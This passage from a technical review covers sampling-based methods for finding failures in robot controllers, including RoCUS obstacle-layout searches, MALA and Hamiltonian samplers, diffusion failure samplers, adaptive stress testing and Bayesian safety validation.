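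Sampling for straight paths cut the mean deviation by about two-thirds for the dynamical system and RRT, but by only a fifth for the imitation policy. Sampling for short paths did not change the imitation policy's mean path length. One possible reason is that the search targeted a length of zero, which no path can come near. With α at 0.1, a path shorter than 90% of random rollouts scores 0.22 and a path a third longer scores 0.07, so the walk favours the shorter path by a factor of only three. A target near the shortest lengths in the random rollouts would have separated the two scores more clearly.

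### What the obstacle layouts revealed

To explain why a controller behaves as it does, which the averages don't show, Zhou and colleagues drew the sampled paths over random ones and mapped where obstacles had become more or less common.

For RRT, the straight paths came from the layouts with an open diagonal corridor described earlier. Surprisingly, the layouts for the dynamical-system controller had slightly more obstacles than usual at the two ends of the corridor. The cause is the *tail effect*, in which the controller keeps bending the robot's motion round an obstacle after the robot has passed it, even if nothing lies ahead. An obstacle near the start or the target can therefore hold the path close to the diagonal.

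With the same controller, a cluster of obstacles in the centre led to both low legibility and high clearance. The robot swung wide to the left or right, which kept it well away from the obstacles but made it hard to tell where it was going. A tester who looked only at clearance would rate these runs highly.

The imitation policy's straighter runs mostly passed to the upper left of the diagonal, even though many obstacles stood there. The arena is symmetrical about the diagonal and the network's design favours neither side, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to chance in generating the demonstrations and training the network. This is plausible, but they infer it by ruling out other causes. Adding a mirror image of every demonstration and retraining the network from many random starting weights would test it more directly. The data would then be balanced, so any remaining bias would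 have to come from training, and about half of the new policies should lean to the right.

They attribute the policy's closeness to obstacles more specifically to how they prepared its training paths. Before training, they smoothed each RRT path by repeatedly moving every point to the midpoint of its two neighbours, unless this would cause a collision. This tightens the path like a string pulled round the obstacles, and the policy learns to move in the same way. The explanation fits their measurements in random layouts, where the policy's mean clearance is 0.262 units, compared with 0.312 for unsmoothed RRT paths.

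The policy gets stuck in roughly 10% of runs, which the training data do not explain. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to the policy's local sensing and lack of memory. The laser scanner reaches only one unit and cannot detect what is behind obstacles, so two layouts can give the policy the same eighteen inputs at some position but require opposite turns. The policy then outputs the same heading in both. More demonstrations of the same kind would not resolve this conflict, but a memory or a map might.

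One result from the 2020 version of the study should be read with caution. When Zhou and colleagues sampled for high clearance, the obstacles gathered in the upper left corner for both the imitation policy and RRT. RRT has no training that could make it favor one corner. Swapping the two coordinates of every point turns an upper-left cluster into a lower-right one that suits RRT equally well, so a complete sample should contain both kinds in equal numbers. The sampling walk probably stayed among the upper-left layouts and never reached their mirror images.

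This symmetry can also be used to check the sampler without extra runs. For RRT in this arena, the obstacle map should look the same when reflected across the diagonal, and if it doesn't, the walk has not run for long enough. The check does not work for the imitation policy, because that policy may really be lopsided. In that case, it is better to repeat the search from independent starts, as Zhou and colleagues did for the leftward bias.

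### An arm that could reach only to the left

For the RRT planner and the reinforcement-learned policy, Zhou and colleagues looked for targets that the arm reaches with little hand movement. For RRT, the hand's mean travel distance fell from 3.74 to 1.19 metres, and most of the sampled targets were on the left. From the starting posture, the planner can reach some targets on the left by moving every joint straight to its final angle, while every target on the right requires at least one intermediate posture. Although the table and divider look the same on both sides, the arm has less room to move on the right because its joints are not symmetrical.

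The reinforcement-learned policy showed no such preference, with targets on both sides. Its mean distance fell from 0.96 to 0.69 metres. Even in random scenarios, the hand travelled only about a quarter as far as with RRT, which does not shorten its paths.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for motions that would mislead an onlooker, in which the hand first moves towards the wrong side of the divider. They found none for the learned policy in 2,000 targets. If the targets were independent and random, the policy's true rate of such motions is probably below 0.15%. RRT often made them, for targets almost anywhere on the right but mainly far back on the left.

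The dynamical-system controller did much worse. Its mathematical guarantee applies only to a single point, but the robot's hand measures 6.3 by 20.7 by 14 centimetres. The usual remedy is to treat the hand as a sphere, but a sphere large enough to cover its longest side would have closed off much of the space under the divider. Zhou and colleagues instead enlarged the divider in the controller's model, extending the edges of its top by 10 centimetres (about half the hand's length) and widening its upright part by 7 centimetres (half the hand's height). In simulation, the hand alone reached the target every time, but the success rate was below 15% with the whole arm attached.

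To find out why, they sampled targets for which the hand ended as close as possible to where it should be. All the successful runs were on the left. The controller steers the hand round the divider but does not account for the rest of the arm, so the forearm or elbow can catch on the divider's edge. The arm's shape makes this more likely when it reaches to the right. Zhou and colleagues then extended the modelled edges to 20 centimetres, which made the hand take a wider route and left more room for the elbow. When they repeated the search, the best runs were spread fairly evenly over both sides.

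This is the study's clearest practical success, but Zhou and colleagues call the improvement drastic without giving a new success rate. The rate can't be calculated from the second search, because that search again selected the best runs. A controller that now succeeded 30% of the time on each side could look much the same as one that succeeded 95% of the time. The larger edges may also put some targets out of the controller's reach, the same objection that applied to the sphere.

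### Would random rollouts have been enough?

The arm's left-sided successes were common enough to find without MCMC. At a success rate of 12%, 100 random targets give about 12 successes. If both sides were equally easy, the chance of all 12 falling on the left would be 1 in 4,096. A plot of 100 random rollouts would probably have revealed the pattern with 1% of the search's computation.

Zhou and colleagues consider the simplest alternative to their sampler, which is to run the controller in N random scenarios and keep the k that show the behaviour most strongly. They object that as N grows, the top k become more extreme but less varied, until they all cluster around the single best scenario. The top k would then leave out other kinds of scenario that produce the behaviour almost as strongly, and it is hard to choose an N that balances extremeness and variety.

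Whether this happens depends on how the tester chooses k. Suppose that two kinds of layout, X and Y, are equally common. In X, the path's deviation from a straight line is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.4 units, and in Y any value from 0.05 to 0.45. These are the proportions each method would return on average:

| Method | Share of X | Share of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10 of 100 | 81% | 19% |
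| Best 10 of 10,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Best 1,000 of 10,000 | 81% | 19% |
| Bell-curve score with α = 0.1 | 85% | 15% |

The objection is correct if k stays at 10 while N grows. If the tester keeps the best tenth instead, the variety remains, and the mixture is close to the one from Zhou and colleagues' bell-curve score.

A tester can draw from exactly the same distribution as the walk by running random scenarios and keeping each one with a probability equal to the height of the bell curve at its behaviour. If behaviours are evenly spread near the target value, this keeps about 7% of the rollouts at α = 0.1, or about 700 independent scenarios from 10,000 rollouts. The 5,000 retained steps of a walk could easily be worth fewer independent scenarios than that, because neighbouring steps are so similar. Setting the width of the bell curve already requires a batch of random rollouts, so the tester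 does part of this work before the walk begins.

The walk becomes worthwhile when the behaviour is much rarer. Lipkis and Agogino are referring to this situation when they write that direct sampling cannot effectively analyse rare failures. The RoCUS searches set α to 0.1, so they do not test how well the method handles such rare behaviour.

### Later criticism

*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* builds partly on work by Zhou and colleagues, which it describes as predicting failure modes with gradient-free MCMC. That description fits RoCUS. The paper criticizes the method because sampling without gradients is inefficient and because it finds failures without offering a way to repair them. The second criticism is fair, since the arm's repair came from people who looked at the samples and worked out what the elbow was doing.

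The description of RoCUS as failure prediction fits its possible uses better than its use in the experiments. None of the six arena searches run on the imitation policy in the table above targeted runs in which the policy got stuck, although this was its most obvious failure. The arm search that led to the repair looked for successful runs.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, write that MCMC struggles to explore the whole space when the scenarios of interest form many separate groups. The one-sided RRT sample in the arena looks like an example of this. Dawson and colleagues also warn that the failures found earlier are out of date once an engineer repairs a controller, so passing all the old tests can create false confidence. Zhou and colleagues sensibly guarded against this by sampling again after changing the arm's controller.

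### Turning the arena runs into nearest-failure searches

A nearest-failure search in the arena needs a nominal layout that the controller can solve. Random layouts are almost useless for studying the region around that layout, because the chance that all thirty coordinates lie within 10 centimetres of their nominal values is at most about one in 17 trillion, even if the points may swap places. The search must therefore replace the flat prior with the distance-based score introduced earlier. The result holds only for the chosen nominal layout, so the tester should repeat the search for several layouts.

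For the imitation policy, the failure rule can be that the robot has not come close enough to the target by the time limit. Straight-line deviation cannot replace this rule, because a robot that drives up the diagonal and gets stuck halfway can have a very low deviation. Failing layouts to start the search from are easy to find, since about 100 of 1,000 random rollouts should fail. Most will be far from the nominal layout, so the search still has to bring them closer.

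The dynamical-system controller has a guarantee for a point robot, so the best place to look for failures is the software that turns the blobs into shapes the controller can handle. This software lays a grid of 150 by 150 cells over the arena, each 1.6 centimetres wide if one unit is a metre, and treats connected obstacle cells as one obstacle. It then fills in hollows until each obstacle is *star-shaped*, meaning any ray from a central reference point crosses the boundary only once. A gap narrower than a cell may disappear. A filled hollow may also overlap a neighbouring obstacle, although the formula that combines obstacles assumes they are separate. To find such cases, the search should move points by well under 1.6 centimetres at a time.

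For RRT, the search also needs the iteration limit and the fresh reruns of each candidate failure discussed earlier.

### Turning the arm runs into nearest-failure searches

The arm task has so few quantities that a grid search would be enough. The targets lie in two boxes, each 45 by 50 by 35 centimetres, which together hold 10,080 grid points at a spacing of 2.5 centimetres. Testing them all takes about as many rollouts as one of the RoCUS searches. The tester can then look up the nearest failing grid point for any nominal target. Small pockets of failure could still lie between the points, and for RRT each target would need several runs.

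The same grid would supply the missing success rate for the repaired dynamical-system controller and show which targets the old version reached but the new one misses. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar comparison as future work, in which the behaviour function takes the trajectories of two controllers in the same scenario. This would help ensure that an update does not introduce new problems.

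For the RRT planner, a failure rule should measure the hand's distance from the original target, because the software can change the planner's goal. The software first looks for joint angles that put the hand at the target. If the arm would collide in that posture, the software simulates the arm moving towards it and uses the position where it comes to rest as the new goal. The planner can then reach its goal while the hand is still short of the original target.

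The reinforcement-learned policy is quite successful inside the two boxes, so its nearest failing target may lie outside them. Moving the divider would be a more interesting test, because the policy's 22 inputs describe the arm, the hand and the target, but not the divider. If someone lowers the divider by 2 centimetres, the policy makes the same movements as before until the arm touches something.

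For this policy, one nominal rollout gives a guaranteed tolerance in the simulator without any search. If the whole arm stays at least 4 centimetres from the divider throughout a successful run, shifting the divider by less than 4 centimetres in any direction cannot make the run fail. With a larger shift, the arm may hit the divider, but it might still slide past and reach the target. The RRT planner and the dynamical-system controller react to the divider, so a single rollout gives no such guarantee for them.

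## Making the sampler faster with gradients, parallel chains and learned proposals

A random walk proposes changes in random directions, which wastes more rollouts as the scenario includes more quantities. Suppose a failing scenario lies 6 units from nominal, measured in expected variation, and the walk takes a step of 2 units. With 2 quantities, the step ends closer to nominal 45% of the time. With 30 quantities this falls to 18%, and with 300 to 0.2%, because almost all directions are then nearly perpendicular to the direction back to nominal. The walk can then only make progress with much smaller steps.

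Disturbances that vary over time quickly add up to this many quantities. For example, six noisy sensor readings at each of 200 time steps make 1,200. The walk also slows down when failures are rare or fall into separate groups.

### A better step that needs no gradient

One improvement works with any simulator. With every quantity measured in units of its spread, the walk first shrinks the current deviation x slightly and then adds fresh noise:

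x′ = √(1 − s²) · x + s · ξ,

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and s, between 0 and 1, sets the step size. Statisticians call this the *preconditioned Crank–Nicolson* proposal. Its steps already leave the Gaussian prior unchanged, so the walk can accept every failure and reject every success. To sample at a higher β, the tester divides the noise by √β.

In the earlier example where the controller fails when z₁ is at least 2, the walk accepts about half of its proposals at s = 0.5 and β = 1, however many irrelevant quantities there are. With 300 irrelevant quantities, a plain random walk with steps of similar size would accept fewer than one proposal in 10,000. The steps still have to get smaller as β grows, because the shrinking moves z₁ back below 2.

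### Langevin and Hamiltonian steps

The gradient of the log density gives the direction in which the log density rises fastest, taking all quantities into account at once. Software can calculate it by *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule to every operation in the simulator and the controller. The gradient is useless under the hard rule that gives every success a density of zero, because the density then depends only on the distance from nominal inside the failure region and has no slope outside it. The tester therefore needs a soft penalty based on a failure margin.

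The *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (MALA) adds a push along the gradient to the random step:

x′ = x + τ ∇log p(x) + η.

Here p is the target density, τ is the step size and η is Gaussian noise with variance 2τ in each quantity. Since the push makes a move and its reverse unequally likely, the acceptance ratio has to correct for it:

a = p(x′) exp(−|x − x′ − τ∇log p(x′)|² / 4τ) / [p(x) exp(−|x′ − x − τ∇log p(x)|² / 4τ)].

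With the earlier soft penalty, width 0.5 and β = 1, the gradient at the nominal scenario is 8 for the obstacle's shift and zero for everything else. With τ = 0.05, the push moves the obstacle 0.4 spreads, or 4 centimetres, towards the robot. The noise changes every quantity by about 0.32 spreads. Without the push, the walk would move the obstacle towards the robot only by chance.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) follows the gradient over a longer path. It treats the scenario as a ball rolling over a landscape in which high density means low ground. The algorithm gives the ball a random momentum r, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and repeats three updates:

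r ← r + (ε/2) ∇log p(x)

x ← x + ε r

r ← r + (ε/2) ∇log p(x)

After L repetitions, the sampler accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where H = −log p(x) + |r|²/2. A path with L = 1 is a MALA step with τ = ε²/2. Longer paths can cross a large part of the failure region in one proposal, but each repetition needs another rollout and its gradient. The *No-U-Turn Sampler* (NUTS) sets the length automatically by stopping the path when it begins to double back.

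### Alternating between failure and repair

Dawson and Fan, in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use MALA to search for failures and to repair the controller. They separate the quantities that a designer can set, such as the weights of a policy, from those that vary in the world. With the design fixed, they sample scenarios from

prior density × exp(cost),

so a scenario scores highly if it is both plausible and costly. They then hold the sampled failures fixed and sample designs from a similar density with the sign of the average cost reversed. The algorithm picks the best design, searches for new failures of that design, and continues for 10 to 100 rounds. In the last rounds it can drop the noise and use plain gradient descent.

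This density favours severe failures and does not include a failure boundary. If the cost is k·z₁ and the prior is a standard bell curve, the density peaks at z₁ = k. In the earlier example, where failures begin at z₁ = 2, the peak is a success when k = 1 and a failure far beyond the boundary when k = 5. A tester who wants the nearest failure can instead use a cost of −k(2 − z₁) for successes and zero for all failures. At β = 1, any k above 2 then puts the peak exactly on the boundary. With k = 10, about 23% of samples are successes, compared with 76% under the bell-shaped penalty.

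In the robot task closest to this report's subject, an arm has to push an object aside, without knocking it over, to reach another one. The object's height, radius, mass, friction and centre of mass can vary, as can the errors in the measured height and radius. The policy, a neural network with about 1,200 parameters, chooses the height and force of the push. Dawson and Fan tested the original and repaired policies on a real seven-joint arm. The original policy knocked over a bottle whose centre of mass was uncertain, and the repaired policy pushed it aside safely.

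In Dawson and Fan's tests, which also include drone formations and power grids, using gradients led to designs that scored up to 10 times lower on the cost function and needed up to 2 times fewer iterations than gradient-free sampling. The 10-fold figure describes the repaired designs, not how close the failures were to the nominal scenario. Computing gradients typically made the program run 2 to 3 times longer, so halving the iterations saves no time by itself. However, Dawson and Fan found that gradients gave a greater advantage on problems with more quantities.

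Some of the benefit came from sampling itself rather than from gradients. Dawson and Fan compared the predicted failures with 100,000 random scenarios for each repaired design. On the formation and power-grid problems, two optimisation methods wrongly indicated that every predicted failure had been repaired. The sampler predicted the worst cases accurately both with and without gradients.

### Sampling whole sequences of disturbances

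Delecki and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) to sample sequences of disturbances. They approximate the prior restricted to failures by weighting each sequence's prior probability by a Gaussian function of its distance to failure, with a variance between 0.01 and 0.1.

In the first test, a neural network balances a pendulum while random torques disturb it at each of 50 time steps. In the second, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and the search varies the car's sensor errors and the pedestrian's acceleration. The third test uses a simulated lunar lander with noisy sensors. The table shows the share of samples that were failures. Particle Gibbs, a gradient-free MCMC method, used 1,000 candidate sequences, or "particles".

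| Test | HMC | Particle Gibbs | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car and pedestrian | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

Delecki and colleagues report that HMC produces failures 5 to 10 times faster in wall-clock time. Their failure rates and total run times imply a larger gain over Monte Carlo, about 30 times for the pendulum and more than 100 times for the other two tests. But these gains don't measure how many different failures HMC finds. Successive HMC samples can be nearly identical, so a chain that never left its first failure would have a failure rate of 100%, whereas Monte Carlo failures are independent.

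The variety of the failures is therefore better evidence. For the car, the gradient-free methods found only collisions caused by sensor errors. HMC also found some in which the pedestrian changed course, including a few where the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. For the pendulum, HMC showed that the controller was weaker on one side. Falls to that side had an average log density of −17.4, compared with −28.1 for falls to the other side. With Gaussian disturbances, higher density means a smaller deviation, so the samples also suggest where to look for the nearest failure.

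### Why contact weakens gradients

All three tests have fairly smooth dynamics. Manipulation involves contact, where a tiny change can decide whether a finger catches an edge or slides past it. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) describes several problems with gradients in contact simulation. In simulators that compute contact forces exactly, the motion changes in sudden jumps. Simulators that treat contact as a stiff spring can be smooth, but their gradient errors grow with stiffness, impact speed and time step length. If a hand isn't touching an object, the gradient doesn't show that moving closer would create contact.

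Softer contact gives smoother gradients but less realistic motion. In a nearest-failure search, it could also move the failure boundary. The 2025 paper adds artificial forces between nearby objects, but only in the gradient calculation. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stiff contact and combines gradients from several slightly perturbed rollouts around it. Both methods are aimed at training or control, and the second multiplies the number of rollouts wherever stiff contact occurs.

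When sampling failures with MALA, the tester can take the gradient from a softened simulator and decide acceptance in the realistic one. The walk still samples the realistic target density if the acceptance ratio uses the softened simulator's gradients for both the forward and reverse proposals. A poor gradient then wastes rollouts but does not change which scenarios count as failures. If the gradient is averaged over random perturbations, the tester has to reuse the same perturbations each time the walk evaluates a given scenario.

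The controller can also make the gradient unusable. An RRT planner with a fixed list of random configurations returns the same path when an obstacle moves slightly, until the obstacle blocks one of the planner's straight lines and the path jumps. The arena's imitation-learned policy chooses among 100 headings, so its output also changes in jumps. The reinforcement-learned arm policy is a better candidate for gradient-based sampling because its outputs are continuous.

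Dawson and Fan prove that, under certain conditions, the number of MALA steps per round grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of quantities. They assume that the cost's gradient changes at a limited rate L, which they acknowledge is false for rigid contact. The prior must also curve more strongly than L outside some radius R. A Gaussian prior has the same curvature everywhere, so if it meets this condition, the target density has only one peak. Other priors allow several peaks inside the radius, but the full bound then contains the factor exp(40LR²), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ when L and R are both 1. The theorem therefore gives little practical assurance for a search with several groups of failures.

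### Many chains and tempering

Gradients help a chain move within a group of failures, but they usually point back into that group when the chain moves away from it, so the tester still needs several chains with different starting points. Delecki and colleagues used 10 chains for the pendulum, 20 for the car and 30 for the lander, with 1,000 samples each. For the lander, which had several isolated groups of failures, they used a separate optimiser to find starting points.

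Suppose one start in ten leads to the group containing the nearest failure. There is then a 35% chance that ten chains all miss it, and a 4% chance that thirty do. The chains can run on separate computers, but each needs its own burn-in. If they never cross between groups, the number of samples in each group depends on where the chains started, so it is not a reliable measure of how common those failures are.

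Parallel tempering helps the chains cross by swapping scenarios between different values of β. If two chains with settings β₁ and β₂ are at distances d₁ and d₂, they swap with probability

min(1, exp((β₁ − β₂)(d₁² − d₂²)/2)).

In the earlier worked example, a chain at β = 10 was stuck at (0, −3), where the target is too low and d² = 9. If a chain at β = 1 has reached an obstacle failure with d² = 5, the exponent is 18, so the two always swap. The stuck chain then reaches the group of obstacle failures without passing through the unlikely scenarios in between.

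Neighbouring chains swap often only if their distances are similar, which requires more chains as the number of quantities grows. For 30 independent quantities, ignoring the failure boundary, two chains swap in about 6% of attempts if their β values differ by a factor of 2, and in about 27% if they differ by a factor of 1.5. Going from β = 1 to β = 128 by factors of 1.5 takes 13 chains, so each step of the chain that looks for the nearest failure requires 13 rollouts.

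Tempering may not always be worth the extra computation. Dawson and Fan included a version that gradually raises the weight of the cost, but it was not needed for convergence on any of their problems.

### Starting chains with reinforcement learning

Lipkis and Agogino find a first failure by using reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbance at each time step. Its reward is the log density of that disturbance, plus a term for moving closer to failure and a bonus for reaching it. With Gaussian disturbances centred on zero, the most likely failure is also the nearest, so the adversary's best sequence is both a candidate for the smallest change and a starting point for the sampler.

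For the drone that can no longer correct its altitude, training took 100,000 rollouts and estimating the failure probability took 10 million. The estimate was 8.6 × 10⁻¹², close to the true value of 9.9 × 10⁻¹². Plain Monte Carlo would need about 100 billion rollouts on average to see a single failure. The estimate came from walks on a series of densities that change gradually from the prior to the prior restricted to failures. A tester who only wants the nearest failure can skip this estimation, which used most of the rollouts.

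Training an adversary is useful when disturbances unfold over time, because the adversary can learn from how the robot responds to each one. If the scenario consists only of obstacle positions fixed before the run, the adversary makes only one decision, and an ordinary optimiser may do as well. The adversary may also keep producing the first kind of failure it learned to cause, so several training runs or other starting points are still necessary.

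### Diffusion models that generate failures

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train such a model to generate disturbance sequences that make a system fail. Their method, DiFS, needs no gradients from the simulator.

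DiFS starts by simulating 10,000 sequences drawn from the prior. It sets a threshold at the 30th or 50th percentile of their failure margins and trains the network on the sequences whose margins fall below it. The network takes the desired margin as an input, so the next round can generate sequences closer to failure. The cycle repeats until the threshold reaches failure. The method resembles subset simulation, with a neural network in place of the short random walks.

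Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues compared DiFS with a reinforcement-learning adversary and with the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most promising samples. Each method had 100,000 simulations on the two problems below. In the first, noisy sensors make a lunar lander miss its pad. In the second, they feed wrong readings to the system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. *Coverage* is the share of failures in a large Monte Carlo sample that lie close to a generated failure.

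| Problem | Method | Failure rate | Coverage | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, 400 quantities | DiFS | 67% | 0.88 | 7.2 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 91% | 0.03 | 9.2 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | none | 0.7 |
| F-16, 1,200 quantities | DiFS | 69% | 0.98 | 7.6 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 41% | 0.002 | 12.9 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.34 | 0.7 |

The reinforcement learner had the highest failure rate on the lander but found almost none of the variety in failures, because it was built to find a single most likely failure. Low coverage matters less in a search for the nearest failure if the learner has found the group that contains it, but we can't tell from the coverage figure whether it has. The Monte Carlo sample for the lander took 2 billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core, so DiFS saves a great deal of computing time.

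DiFS assumes a fixed starting situation. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, let the starting positions and speeds vary. Their network generates sensor errors that may make a car collide with another vehicle at an intersection. They trained a separate model for each direction from which the other vehicle can arrive:

| Other vehicle from | Monte Carlo failure rate | Diffusion failure rate | Coverage | Training hours |
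|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21% | 0.80 | 16 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 31 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 0.78 | 33 |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 90 |

With the network, failures are about 150,000 times more frequent than under Monte Carlo for vehicles from the south, but only 6 times more frequent for vehicles from the north. The northern model also took the longest to train. Wang and colleagues collected 1,892 failures for the northern vehicles with 2.5 million plain simulations, so a tester whose simulations run quickly might reasonably skip the network there.

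The models can miss whole groups of failures. More than half of the known failures from the west had no generated failure nearby. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) first tried one model for all four directions, but the more common failures from the north dominated the training data and the model overlooked the others. Later compressing each model's 1,000 denoising steps into one cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28, but coverage for the north fell from 0.90 to 0.20. The compressed models suit planning on a moving car, but a tester working offline has little reason to give up that much coverage.

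Even high coverage doesn't guarantee that the sample includes the nearest failure. The reference samples contain roughly 1,000 to 1,900 failures per problem. If one failure in 1,000 is of an unusual kind, a reference sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and coverage then doesn't measure whether the model missed it. The models also learn to generate typical failures instead of near ones. A tester should start walks at a high β from the generated failures, choosing some from each distinct group as well as those with the smallest deviations.

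### Choosing a sampler

None of these studies compares all the methods on the same robot task, so the table gives rules of thumb. At one second per rollout, 10,000 rollouts take about 3 hours on one processor core, 100,000 take 28 hours and 10 million take nearly four months.

| Simulator and controller | Quantities | Rollouts available | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to about 50 | 10,000 or more | Several gradient-free walks from different failures |
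| Smooth and differentiable | More than 50 | 10,000 or more | MALA, then HMC if the walk still moves slowly |
| Differentiable, with frequent contact | More than 50 | 50,000 or more | MALA with softened gradients, checked against gradient-free walks |
| Not differentiable, disturbances over time | Hundreds | 100,000 or more | Reinforcement learning to find starts, or a diffusion model if variety matters |
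| Any | Any | Fewer than about 1,000 | A direct optimiser instead of MCMC |

Before using gradients, the tester can time 100 rollouts with and without them. If gradients triple the time per rollout, they save time overall only when the sampler needs less than a third as many rollouts. If failures are likely to fall into separate groups, the tester should use part of the compute budget for more starting points before running longer chains.

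## When to use optimisation, tree search or boundary sampling instead

A Markov chain Monte Carlo search uses most of its rollouts to describe a population of failures. A tester who needs only one small failure can often find it in fewer rollouts with one of the methods below. These methods differ in how many rollouts they need, whether they can rule out a smaller failure, and how many kinds of failure they find.

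### Minimising the deviation directly

The simplest alternative is to define an objective function over scenarios and minimise it with a general-purpose optimiser. Corso and colleagues describe a two-part function for finding the most likely failure. It equals the failure margin when the system succeeds and minus the probability density when the system fails, so the optimiser first looks for a failure and then for a likelier one.

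Probability densities become very small when there are many quantities. With 30 independent quantities measured in units of their spread, a Gaussian prior has a density of about 10⁻¹² even at the nominal scenario, so an objective based on density barely changes from one failure to the next. To find the nearest failure, the tester can instead give each failure the objective value d − D, where d is its deviation and D is slightly more than the largest deviation allowed. Every failure then has a negative value, and the nearest one has the lowest.

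Once the tester has a failure, perhaps from the hit-and-run search described earlier, *bisection* can find one closer to the nominal scenario. The tester runs the scenario halfway between the nominal one and the failure, then repeats the step on whichever half still has a success at one end and a failure at the other. Starting from a failing shift of 20 centimetres, eight rollouts locate a switch between success and failure to within a millimetre.

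Bisection searches only one line through the space of scenarios. If the failure boundary is flat and the line runs at 60 degrees to the shortest route to it, the failure that bisection finds is twice as far from the original scenario as the nearest one. The optimiser therefore also has to vary the direction. It can do this without gradients, and the same approach can search over object shapes, as described later for grasping policies.

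### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* trains a reinforcement-learning adversary, like the one Lipkis and Agogino use, to cause failure through likely disturbances. Written as a reward, the rule that Corso and colleagues give is:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for disturbance xₜ in simulator state sₜ, while the run continues without a failure
- 0 on reaching a failure
- −λ if the run ends without a failure.

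They print the rule as a cost, but the log probability in it has the sign of a reward.

The first term measures closeness because, for Gaussian disturbances centred on zero, the log densities over a run add up to −d²/2 plus a constant for each step. Among runs of equal length, the failure with the highest reward is therefore the nearest one.

When runs end at the moment of failure, their lengths differ, so the constant added at each step can change the ranking. For example, one failure might occur after 10 steps at distance 4, and another after 20 steps at distance 3. If the spread is 1 unit, the constant is −0.92 and the totals are −17.2 and −22.9, so the more distant failure scores higher. With a unit ten times larger, the spread is 0.1, the constant is +1.38 and the nearer failure scores higher. Dropping the constant and rewarding −zₜ²/2, where zₜ is the disturbance in units of its spread,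 removes this dependence on units.

The penalty λ limits how large a deviation the adversary will make. With the constant removed, a failure at distance d earns −d²/2 and doing nothing earns −λ, so the adversary does better by causing the failure only if d is less than √(2λ). In the earlier example of the drone that cannot correct its altitude, the nearest failure is at distance 6.7, so λ has to exceed 22.5. With a smaller penalty, the best strategy is to do nothing, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the drone is safe. A tester who cares only about deviations up to 4 can set λ to 8.

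Lipkis and Agogino used 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts to train an adversary. Training does not guarantee that the best failure the adversary finds is the nearest one, and the adversary may miss most other kinds of failure, as happened in the earlier lunar-lander comparison.

### Bayesian safety validation

If each rollout takes minutes, even 10,000 are too many. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a fast statistical model, called a *surrogate*, to the rollouts so far and uses it to choose the next scenario. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) adapts this to systems that report only success or failure.

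Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the outcome of an untested scenario from nearby tested ones and says how uncertain the prediction is. An S-shaped curve turns the prediction into a failure probability between 0 and 1. Each round selects three scenarios:

1. The first has the greatest uncertainty, weighted by the prior, to look for new failure regions.
2. The second lies near the predicted failure boundary, where f(1 − f) is largest for a predicted failure probability f. Uncertainty adds a small bonus, and the prior again supplies a weight.
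3. The third is a random draw from the prior, restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure.

The tester runs all three and refits the surrogate. At the end, the method returns the observed failure with the highest prior density. Because the controller actually failed in that scenario, the scenario's distance is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, even if the surrogate is wrong elsewhere.

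The first two rules raise the prior density to the power 1/(αt), where t is the round number and α is a constant. With a Gaussian prior and α = 1, a scenario at distance 2 has 400 times the weight of one at distance 4 in the first round, but only 1.8 times in the tenth. Weakening the preference for small deviations in this way helps the search map the whole boundary, but a tester who wants only the nearest failure should keep that preference strong.

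One of the test problems has two square failure regions and a Gaussian prior with a spread of 1 in each of two quantities. Taking the prior's centre as the nominal scenario, we can convert the densities that Moss and colleagues report into distances. Each method had 999 evaluations:

| Method | Share of tests that failed | Distance of the most likely failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian safety validation | 48% | 2.88 |
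| Regular grid | 4.4% | 2.97 |
| Latin hypercube (random, evenly spread along each axis) | 5.3% | 2.97 |
| Sobol sequence (a fixed, evenly spread pattern) | 5.3% | 3.07 |
| Uniform random sampling | 5.3% | 3.23 |

A plain grid came within 3% of the best distance, so the surrogate is hardly worth using when there are only two quantities and the simulator is fast. Its advantage is that it needs fewer evaluations. In a separate experiment with only 90 evaluations, the three rules together reached a distance of about 2.89, which is smaller than the grid's result with 999. Exploration alone reached 3.55 and boundary refinement alone 3.59.

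Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images from a flight simulator. The search varied the glide slope and the distance to the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 caused a missed detection, whereas sampling from the prior would have produced about six. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58% after just over 400 evaluations. The most likely failure was about 2.6 spreads from the prior's peak.

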